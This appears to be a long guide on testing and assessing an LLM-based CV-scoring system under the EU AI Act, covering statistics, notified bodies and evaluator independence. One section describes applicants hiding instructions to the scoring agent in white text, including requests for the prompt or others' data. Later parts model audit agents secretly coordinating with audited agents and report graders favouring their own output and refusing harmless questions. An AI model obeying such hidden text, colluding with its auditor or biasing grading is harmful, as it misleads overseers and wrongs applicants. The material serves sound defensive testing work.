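A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 clean trials are still compatible with a true rate near 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is 3/n.

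### Subgroups

Suppose the system makes 12 errors among the 400 applicants and passes. Fifty of the applicants list parental leave, and the system wrongly rejects 4 of them (8%), compared with 8 of the other 350 (2.3%). The gap is 5.7 percentage points, but its margin of error is nearly 8 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 13 points. If the vendor tested 400 people in each group and found the same rates, the range would be about 3 to 9 points, and the gap would clearly be real.

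The pass rule requires results that rule out a large gap, because a rule that passed every gap that might be due to chance would reward vendors for testing too few people. The vendor should also choose the groups in advance. If it compares 20 groups that the system treats equally, it can expect about one false alarm at the 95% confidence level.

A test that changes one detail in each CV needs fewer cases. Suppose the vendor scores 200 CVs with and without a year of parental leave. Adding the leave moves 30 applicants below a score of 60 and 6 above it. If the leave made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. But this method measures only the effect of the changed detail. It would miss a disadvantage from something else the group has in common, such as part-time jobs, so the vendor needs both kinds of test.

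The instructions for use should state which groups the provider tested. Punzi and colleagues also ask how the provider will tell the employer that a CV comes from someone in an untested group, and what recruiters should do then. A reasonable default would be to leave that CV unscored and send it to a person.

### Repeated runs and close variants

Testing a language model takes several runs per case, while a conventional program needs only one. The model may give the same CV a score of 63 today and 58 tomorrow, and small changes in wording can also change the score.

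*Humanity's First Exam* measures this problem. It contains 544 questions in 136 groups, each with one original question and three close variants that test the same skill. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would be right on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries across a group.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries across four variants |
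|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 percentage points apart on a single try and 29 points apart when they have to be right on all 16 tries. Some widening is inevitable with repeated tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 right on only 70% of questions. It reaches 92% because it tends to fail the same questions repeatedly.

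On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. One run is enough to find a CV that the system always misreads. If the system misreads a CV one time in six, one run has a 17% chance of revealing the problem and six runs have a 67% chance.

Variants matter because success on one version of a question is weak evidence of success on the others. Among the 12 best models, most groups of four questions with any failure had only one failing question, and the model solved the other three on every run. To test the recruitment system, the vendor could reorder a CV's sections, write dates differently, replace "led" with "managed", and save the file in another format. None of these changes should affect whether a qualified person scores above 60.

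The exam's failure rates would not apply to recruitment. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel got wrong, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks of the same difficulty. People were not perfectly consistent either. Four people answered each original question, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136. The vendor should therefore also give its recruiters the same CV twice, some weeks apart, and compare their consistency with the system's.

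Repeating runs on the same CVs is no substitute for testing more applicants. Six runs of 400 CVs give 2,400 results, and treating them as 2,400 people would shrink the margin of error from 2.1 points to 0.9. The smaller margin is too optimistic because runs on the same CV tend to succeed or fail together. Kelly and colleagues calculated their margins by group of questions for this reason.

### Faults

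In the fault tests, the vendor deliberately breaks parts of the system. It can remove a page during file conversion, cut a profile short as it passes between agents, make a call to the model time out, or return an answer from the wrong model. The system should stop and send the application to a person instead of scoring incomplete data.

If the system catches the fault in all 300 trials, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 1% of such faults. If 800 CVs a year lose a page, up to eight applicants a year might then get a score based on only part of their CV. The 1% figure applies only to the kinds of fault the vendor tested, in the proportions it tested them.

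The vendor should include missing answers in its results. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions on 1.6% of runs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit before answering on 2.0% of runs. An empty reply must never count as a score of zero. Punzi and colleagues also ask providers to set targets for how long the system runs between failures and how long repairs take, and to name the person accountable for both.

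### Hostile text inside a CV

An applicant can hide an instruction to the scoring agent in white text on a white background, which recruiters call white-fonting. The vendor can test for this by adding such instructions to CVs from unqualified people and comparing the scores with those of the original CVs. The testers should also try instructions in tiny print, in file properties, in other languages, and in plain view. Some attacks should target the checking agent, and some should ask for the prompt or for other applicants' data.

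The 3/n rule does not apply to these tests because it assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, and attackers change their approach when one fails. If the same trick fails 300 times, that shows only that this trick rarely works. A tester who has several days to study the system and adapt provides better evidence. Every attack that succeeds should become a permanent test case.

Defences can also harm honest applicants. Comparing the text in the file with the text visible on the page reveals most hidden instructions, but some CV templates contain invisible text that the applicant never wrote. The vendor should run the defence on a few hundred ordinary CVs to see how many it flags. A person should review any flagged applications, because rejecting them automatically would wrongly exclude some honest applicants.

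### Retesting after a change

A new model can be better on average and worse for some applicants. Suppose the old and new releases each wrongly reject 12 of the 400, but only 4 people are wrongly rejected by both. The error rate is unchanged, although the new release wrongly rejects 8 people whom the old one scored correctly. The vendor should compare the releases person by person and read those 8 CVs.

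Changing a model's settings can affect its accuracy as much as switching to another model. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistent accuracy fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon did better overall than the more expensive flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, so a higher price doesn't always mean greater reliability. The vendor should record the reasoning setting with each release and retest when the setting changes.

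Testing 400 qualified applicants with four versions of each CV, six runs and three agents takes 28,800 model calls. At 60 calls a minute, the test takes eight hours, so the vendor can run it overnight before every release.

Frequent retesting gradually makes the test set less reliable. A system with a true error rate of 5% passes the 12-error rule by luck about 4% of the time. If the vendor tries ten such versions, each on fresh applicants, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%. The vendor should record every attempt, including failures, and regularly replace some of the test applications.

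### One employer's applicants

A good result on the vendor's test set or a public benchmark may not hold for a particular employer. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 3% of qualified people who send an ordinary text file and 15% of those who send a photo of a printed CV. If one in ten people in the test set sent a photo, the overall rate is 4.2%. At an employer that hires warehouse staff, half the applicants may send photos, which would raise the rate to 9% without any change to the system. Such a difference between file types is plausible, given that visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

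The share of applicants who are qualified also affects how reliable a high score is. Suppose 95% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people score above 60. If half of the people in the benchmark are qualified, about 90% of those above 60 are qualified. If only 5% of an employer's applicants are qualified, the figure falls to 33%, and recruiters who expected a reliable shortlist will get one on which two out of three people are unqualified.

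Employers also define "qualified" differently. One may treat a forklift licence as essential, while another trains new staff itself. A system tested against the first employer's criteria may do worse with the second's, even if the CVs are identical.

The vendor can help by declaring error rates for each file type, language and kind of job, with the number of people each figure is based on. An employer can then weight the rates by its own mix of applicants, as in the warehouse example. If the vendor declares only a single accuracy figure, the employer can't tell whether it holds for its own applicants. The employer should also test the system on a few hundred of its past applications before using it on live ones, and afterwards check for breaches of the weekly alert thresholds.

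## Choosing between self-assessment, a notified body and an outside evaluator

Once the vendor has its test results, an independent notified body must verify that the system meets the Act's requirements for most biometric systems and many regulated products. Recruitment software does not need this verification, although the European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. People often mistakenly assume that every high-risk system needs it, and TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, stated in a press release on PresseBox that AI products in higher risk classes do.

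Under Article 43(2), providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover areas from critical infrastructure to the courts, assess their own systems. The Act calls this procedure internal control, and the recruitment vendor must use it. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a list of the types of system for which member states can designate notified bodies. The only Annex III systems on the list are biometric, so member states cannot designate a notified body for recruitment systems.

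### Finding the right procedure

The provider of a high-risk system can find its procedure by answering four questions in order:

1. Is the system covered by a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices? If so, the provider follows that law's assessment procedure, even if the system also appears in Annex III.
2. Is it high-risk because of a product in Section B, such as a car, an aircraft or (since July 2026) a machine? If so, Article 43 does not apply, and the AI requirements will come through the sector's own law.
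3. Does it identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their biometric data, or infer their emotions? If not, the provider uses internal control.
4. If it does, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15? If so, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If not, it must use a notified body.

The recruitment vendor answers no to the first three questions. Adding a feature that compares an applicant's face with their passport would not change those answers, because Annex III excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be. A feature that inferred emotions from video interviews would probably fall under the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, so it would not lead to a notified body assessment either.

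### How the missing standards affect biometrics

Under the fourth question, biometrics companies can avoid a notified body, but only once the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are finished. The 2026 amendments did not change this part of Article 43. The full set of standards may not be ready by 2 December 2027, so a biometrics company should plan to use a notified body.

The Commission could restore the choice by adopting common specifications. Article 41 allows this if the standards have missed their deadline and no reference to them is likely to appear in the *Official Journal* within a reasonable period.

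A recruitment vendor with no standard to follow still decides for itself whether its solutions meet the Act's requirements, whereas a biometrics company in that position needs a notified body to assess them.

Two special rules determine who does the assessment. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. If the AI Office supervises the system because one company makes both the system and its underlying model, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but has a notified body carry it out.

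### Regulated products

For products in Section A, the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the product's usual assessment. The amended Article 43(3) makes clear that high-risk status does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. In practice, manufacturers cannot use this option until those standards or specifications exist.

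*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the German body that accredits assessors, mapped the procedures in the product laws before the amendments passed. It found that many of them did not require audits of the manufacturer's quality management system, which are central to the AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies. The amended Article 43(3) fills this gap by requiring an assessment of the quality management system and periodic audits.

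Their other main criticism still applies. A product's AI counts as high-risk only if product law already requires third-party assessment, and those laws may not account for how AI changes the product's risks. For example, medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, so custom-made software that informs life-or-death diagnoses can fall outside the AI Act's product route.

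### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI, which contains the internal control procedure, is less than a page long. Together with the formalities that follow, the recruitment vendor has six steps to complete before its first sale:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It could take the last ten prompt changes and check that each has an approval, a test report and an updated technical file.
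2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets each requirement in Articles 9 to 15. For accuracy, it would compare the test result with the limit it set in advance.
3. It verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. If the file states that the checking agent receives the original CV, event 6 in the log shows whether it does.
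4. It signs the EU declaration of conformity.
5. It adds the CE marking, the mark by which a provider indicates that its product meets EU requirements.
6. It registers itself and the system in the EU database.

Annex VI does not require a report on the first three steps, so a careless vendor could complete the self-assessment with little more than a signature. A vendor would be wise to record who judged each requirement, on what date and from which evidence. Someone other than the engineer who wrote the prompts should do this. The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues can serve as a checklist, with the vendor adding its own test results wherever an entry only confirms that a safeguard exists.

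Under Annex V, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the declaration identifies the system, the provider, any standards used and the person who signed. The vendor must keep the declaration up to date and translate it into a language that authorities can easily understand in each country where the vendor sells the system.

Software delivered online carries a digital CE marking, which users must be able to reach easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. The provider could put it on the login page. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. An employer that sees the marking without a number knows that the provider assessed the system itself.

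Registration makes some of the vendor's information public. The entry describes the system's purpose, its input data and how it works, lists the countries where it is sold, and includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Since the instructions must state the system's accuracy, applicants and journalists will be able to read the vendor's figures. A city council that uses the system for hiring must register its own use, but a private employer does not have to. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers, and those for policing and migration go into a section closed to the public.

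### Assessment by a notified body

Annex VII sets out the longer procedure for biometric systems.

The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not made the same application to any other. The body first assesses the quality management system and gives a reasoned decision. It then examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. It can demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can examine the trained model itself only when all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

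If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years (five for regulated products) and renewable after reassessment. The provider then signs the declaration, adds the CE marking and registers the system, as under internal control. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

After the sale, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. The provider must tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the recruitment vendor makes that decision itself. If the vendor had recognised the edit to its parsing prompt as a change worth reporting, a notified body might have asked in March 2028 why the prompt would ignore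 entries without an employer's name.

### Who can be a notified body

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the systems it assesses. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop, market or use such systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. The body may still use an assessed system it needs for its own operations.

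A notified body must have permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI. It must be able to evaluate work done by outside experts, and it remains fully responsible for what its subcontractors do. It also needs liability insurance.

These rules still let the provider pay the body that assesses it, but they make it harder to shop around for a lenient one, because notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they refuse or withdraw.

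To become a notified body, an organisation applies to its national notifying authority, usually with an accreditation certificate as evidence of competence. *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that notification is the official message to the Commission and the other member states that a body has been verified and designated. They then have two weeks to object, or two months if the body has no accreditation certificate.

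Very few bodies, and possibly none, have completed this process. *EU's AI Watchdog*, an article on the news aggregator BriefGlance, reports that the testing company DEKRA was the first to be accredited for high-risk biometric systems, but accreditation alone does not make it a notified body. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation might not begin until early 2027 because the necessary implementing acts were missing. Its members want an easier path to this work, so they have reason to stress the delay. However, a list of planned guidelines posted on IPEX, the EU parliaments' document exchange, includes one on how to designate these bodies, which suggests that the process is still unsettled. The Commission must publish a list of notified bodies, and a biometrics company should check it before signing a contract.

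The Omnibus gave product makers some relief by letting bodies that already assess products under Section A also assess the AI in them, if their independence and competence have been checked against the main rules in Article 31. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A recital in the text published by the European Union describes this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If that is right, it would lapse about six months before the requirements for products start to apply. But the article sets only a deadline for applying, so a body that applies in time can probably continue after the 18 months.

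### What a voluntary evaluator can add

The recruitment vendor can still hire an outside evaluator. Suppose the vendor's own test finds that its system wrongly rejects 8 of 400 qualified applicants (2%), and an evaluator using fresh applications finds 26 of 400 (6.5%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The engineers may have adjusted the prompts to suit their own test set, or the two teams may define "qualified" differently. Either way, it is better for the vendor to learn this before signing the declaration.

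An evaluator's report does not create a presumption of conformity or relieve the vendor of responsibility, and no authority has to accept its conclusions. TÜV SÜD stated in the same press release that its voluntary certificate neither replaces the declaration of conformity nor entitles a manufacturer to use the CE marking. Cybersecurity is a partial exception. Under Article 42, a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme creates a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements it covers, if the *Official Journal* has published the scheme's reference.

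The report can still serve as evidence. The vendor can include it in the technical documentation, and authorities take a company's precautions into account when they set a fine. But if the report gives the vendor reason to think that a system already on the market doesn't comply, Article 20 requires the vendor to correct the system immediately, so a vendor that ignores the report may end up worse off than one that never commissioned one.

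### What to put in the contract

The Act does not regulate voluntary evaluations, so their value depends largely on the contract. These are possible terms for the recruitment system:

| Term | What to agree | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The release in use, every prompt, the rule gate's code, and logs without names; the evaluator chooses the test cases | A demonstration with CVs chosen by the vendor |
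| Scope | The whole of one numbered release, with the error and the pass rule defined in advance | "An assessment of fairness" |
| Payment | A fixed fee, half in advance and half on delivery, whatever the result | A final payment that depends on the vendor accepting the report |
| Right to publish | The evaluator may publish 30 days after delivery, and the vendor may add a reply | Publication only with the vendor's consent |
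| Redaction | Only personal data, unfixed security flaws and listed trade secrets; the report marks every cut | Removal of anything the vendor considers confidential |

The vendor can't grant access to things it doesn't control, so it may need its model supplier's permission for hostile tests and the employer's agreement before the evaluator sees real applications. It should settle both before the work starts, or the evaluator may test only the parts that were easy to access.

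Scope matters because a report can go out of date within weeks. If the vendor edits a prompt every month, a report on the March release does not cover the April one. The contract could include a cheaper retest after each significant change and bar the vendor from advertising an old result for a new release.

Redaction can undermine the right to publish. The vendor has a good reason to remove the exact wording of a prompt, but not the error rate for applicants who have taken parental leave. The evaluator should be free to say when a redaction affects the conclusions, and someone both sides accept should settle disputes.

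Two AI companies published comparable terms for evaluators of their general models in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

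METR's terms at Anthropic are the better template for access and for limiting redactions. A recruitment vendor that copies OpenAI's terms should define "confidential" and set a maximum delay. Neither arrangement tests how a model performs inside a recruitment product, so the resulting reports can't replace the vendor's own evaluation.

### New York's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which allows an employer to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates.

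Local Law 144 sets no passing score. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's rate is 0.7 times the men's. The law allows the employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit summaries from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is ignoring the law or has no such tool.

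*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, helps explain the low numbers. It found that the narrow definition let most companies consider their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The New York State Comptroller then reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls did not reach the right department. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

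New York's experience is better evidence about weak enforcement than about outside audits, since so few audits took place. The EU has avoided one of the city's mistakes, because its database shows authorities which providers consider their Annex III systems exempt. But the shortened registration form no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons. The EU could easily repeat the city's other mistake of waiting for complaints, which rejected applicants rarely know enough to make.

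### Should more systems need outside assessment?

The main argument for wider third-party assessment is that the vendor has a conflict of interest, because it alone decides whether the system is ready and earns nothing until the system is on sale. Applicants can't inspect the system, and an authority might not examine it until people have already lost jobs. It is also hard to see why a system that ranks 40,000 applicants a year should be exempt if third-party assessment is justified for one that sorts people by their faces.

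Cost is a common objection. If an assessment cost EUR 40,000, one employer with 40,000 applications would pay EUR 1 per application, and 20 such employers sharing the cost would each pay EUR 0.05 per application. An established vendor could afford the assessment, but a start-up with one small customer might not. Frequent updates would raise the cost, because the assessor would have to review each change that might affect compliance.

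The shortage of qualified bodies is a more serious obstacle. If ten bodies could each assess 20 systems a year, 1,000 recruitment and credit systems would take them five years. Providers would have to wait unless assessors hurried, and a rushed certificate might be worse than none because employers would trust it more than the vendor's own declaration.

Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have also criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. An assessor that fails too many systems may lose customers to a more lenient one. Letting a public authority choose the assessor would weaken the incentive to be lenient, even if the provider still paid. The rules for biometric systems under the AI Office already work roughly this way. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the provider pays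 the body directly.

The EU could extend outside assessment to recruitment without a new law. Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to move systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to the notified-body procedure, or to parts of it, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. They don't have enough now, so requiring outside assessment for all these systems in December 2027 would be a mistake.

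Nobody knows how well internal control works, because nobody has yet had to use it. Market surveillance authorities could find out by selecting self-assessed systems at random in 2028 and repeating part of the assessment. If they checked 50 recruitment systems and found that providers had declared much too low an error rate for 20 of them, the case for outside assessment would be strong. If they found only two such systems, it would be better to spend the money on more random checks than on outside assessment.

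## Measuring how independent an evaluator is

An outside evaluator can meet every legal rule on money, ownership and staff and still make the same mistakes as the recruitment system it tests. Suppose it uses an AI grader (a language model that judges other models' output) that runs on the same model as the scoring agent. If that model undervalues applicants with career breaks, the grader will probably undervalue them too and approve their low scores.

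Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an evaluator's independence instead of treating it as yes-or-no. They assign a grade from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the evaluator, what technology it shares with the system it evaluates, and who could have altered its evidence.

| Grade | Control | Shared technology | Evidence |
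|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators assess themselves | Same model version, prompts, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation, under the same management | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Ordinary logs, which the company that runs the system can rewrite |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the assessed company hires and pays | Different model, supplier and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records with outside checkpoints, which expose later changes |
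| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, a separate route to the data, and fixed checks that others can repeat | Records from secure hardware that certifies which software produced them |

When people repeat a check themselves, they share no AI component with the system, so the check can earn a 3 for technology. If either side refuses to disclose what it runs on, the technology grade cannot exceed 1. The disclosure has to cover the configuration actually running, because a safeguard the vendor lists may not have loaded.

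Evidence gets the lowest grade of any record behind the conclusion. The signatures and checkpoints described earlier get a 2, because a vendor can still write a false record and then sign it. Secure hardware makes that harder, but it proves only which software ran, not that it worked correctly.

### What the evidence covers

The evidence grade measures the integrity of the records, not their completeness. Suppose an evaluator asks for all 40,800 events from the 3,400 applications of March 2028, and the vendor's export tool stops at 10,000 rows. Every row is authentic, but about three quarters of the month's events are missing.

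Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require a declared scope for each record that a conclusion relies on, covering whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the evaluator excluded and why. They cite a company that monitors public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because its readings of them might be partial. For 74 of the 82, the reading had stopped at exactly the size limit of the company's own tool.

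A record that doesn't declare its scope may support conclusions only about the part that somebody observed. Evaluators report the scope beside the grades, but the scope does not affect the grades.

### Why the lowest grade counts

An evaluation's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, on the reasoning that a vendor seeking an undeserved good report needs only one weakness. The vendor can dictate the findings of an evaluator it controls, an evaluator that uses the same technology is likely to miss the same faults, and altered evidence can support a false account. Even if a regulator appoints the evaluator, the evaluation therefore gets an overall grade of 0 when the evaluator runs the vendor's model on the vendor's own account of events.

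The rule has a serious weakness because the three scales have no common unit. Nothing shows that a 2 for control protects as well as a 2 for technology. Splitting one grade on the control scale into two would change overall grades even though the evaluations themselves had not changed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the lowest-grade rule in a mathematical model of audits, across all 64 combinations of the three grades. Taking the lowest grade overstated the protection in 27% of combinations, compared with 92% for averaging the grades. Multiplying them overstated it in 16%, but understated it more often than taking the lowest did. Part of the case for the lowest grade is therefore that it is easy to read, since it shows which part of the evaluation is weakest.

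The rule also works better for assessing a dishonest vendor than an honest one. A vendor that only wants to find its own mistakes benefits from a better grader even if its logs are still graded 1. Evaluators should publish all three grades so that readers can see details that a single number omits.

### How shared errors let faults through

The technology grade matters because evaluators that resemble the system tend to miss the same faults. Let p_A be the chance that the system's own checks miss a fault and p_B the chance that the evaluator misses it. If the two misses are unrelated, the chance that both happen is p_A × p_B.

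The correlation r measures how far the misses coincide. It is 0 if they are unrelated and, when both miss equally often, 1 if they always miss the same faults. For two yes-or-no events, the definition of correlation is

r = (P(both miss) − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

and rearranging it gives

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + r √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

If each side misses 10% of faults, the square root is 0.09. Out of 10,000 faults, the system's own checks miss 1,000, and the evaluator reduces that number as follows:

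| Correlation r | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 280 |
| 0.44 | 496 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

An evaluator that catches 90% of faults overall catches only about half of the faults the system missed when r = 0.44, and none of them when r = 1.

Adding more evaluators helps less than it seems to. If n independent evaluators each miss a fault with probability p, the variance of their average result is p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each evaluator's misses tend to coincide with those of the other n − 1. The group is then only as informative as a smaller number of independent evaluators:

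effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r. At r = 0.5, even a thousand evaluators are worth fewer than two independent ones.

### Nine judges with two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this effect with nine language models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct.

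The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence that the models were right. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

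Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effective number fell to 1.93 with the best model from each of the seven families, and to 1.94 when the models were asked to reason step by step before answering.

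Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. In three datasets, groups of ten human labels were equivalent to about four to six independent votes. That estimate assumes the annotators are interchangeable, so it may overstate how independent they are.

Ghanem and Al-Bander rounded Kohli's result to two votes and worked backwards to r ≈ 0.44, the value at which 496 faults go undetected. At Kohli's own average of 0.391, about 452 would go undetected. Either number is only a rough guide for audits, because judging sentences is a different task from finding faults in a recruitment system.

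The correlation between pairs of evaluators also doesn't determine how many faults a larger panel misses. Suppose again that each evaluator misses 10% of faults, with r ≈ 0.44. If every evaluator misses certain faults, a panel of nine might miss 464 of 10,000. If faults instead range smoothly from easy to hard to detect, the panel might miss only 94. A panel of two misses the same number in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing three or more evaluators together. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations.

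### What the model predicts for different audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to an imagined agent that checks a company's invoices. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with changed payment details, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the audited agent and the auditing one. Of the faults the agent misses, the table shows the share that each audit would find and report.

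| Audit | Grades (control, technology, evidence) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, signed logs with checkpoints | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, hardware-certified records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
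| Outside firm, different technology, hardware-certified records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |

These figures come from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, not from real audits. For the internal audit on the same model family, they assumed that 90% of the grader's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent. Under that assumption, the grader catches 9.9% of what the agent missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which lowers the share reported to 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). Plausible changes to these two assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros come from a separate assumption that ordinary logs can never reveal the other two faults.

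The model also leaves out any testing by the internal team's own people, so a team that rereads documents itself could find far more than 5.9%. It doesn't count false alarms either, so an auditor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

The comparison between rows is more useful than the percentages. In this model, an internal team with different technology and secure records finds far more than an outside firm on the same model family, except when somebody rewrites the log. Paying an outside firm may therefore not be the vendor's best first step. Under the lowest-grade rule, however, the internal team gets only a 1 and ranks below an audit with 2 on every scale, even though that audit's worst case in the model is lower, 45.8% against 51.6%.

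### Do AI graders favour their own output?

The measured evidence on AI graders comes from tests in which researchers know which model wrote which text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) describes the test closest to recruitment. It used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Several language models rewrote the opening summaries, and each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same candidate.

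After adjusting for measurable differences in writing quality, Xu and colleagues found that most of the models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own text. A bias of 67% means that the model picked its own version about 84% of the time and the human one 16%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the employer's model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text, or adding votes from smaller models, cut the bias by 17% to 63% of its original size.

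The models were from 2024 and were given only the summaries, so the effect on full applications today may be smaller. The recruitment vendor should still test for it. A grader built on the same model as the scoring agent is a poor choice for that test because it would probably share the preference and approve the ranking.

Newer models show the same tendency. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. Because each comparison is between rankings of the same answer, the gap can't be explained by some models writing better answers.

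Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias. The main rankings in that experiment were already anonymous, and revealing the names slightly reduced it. The bias can also extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. An evaluator should therefore not use any model from the scoring agent's family.

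### Do AI graders agree with experts?

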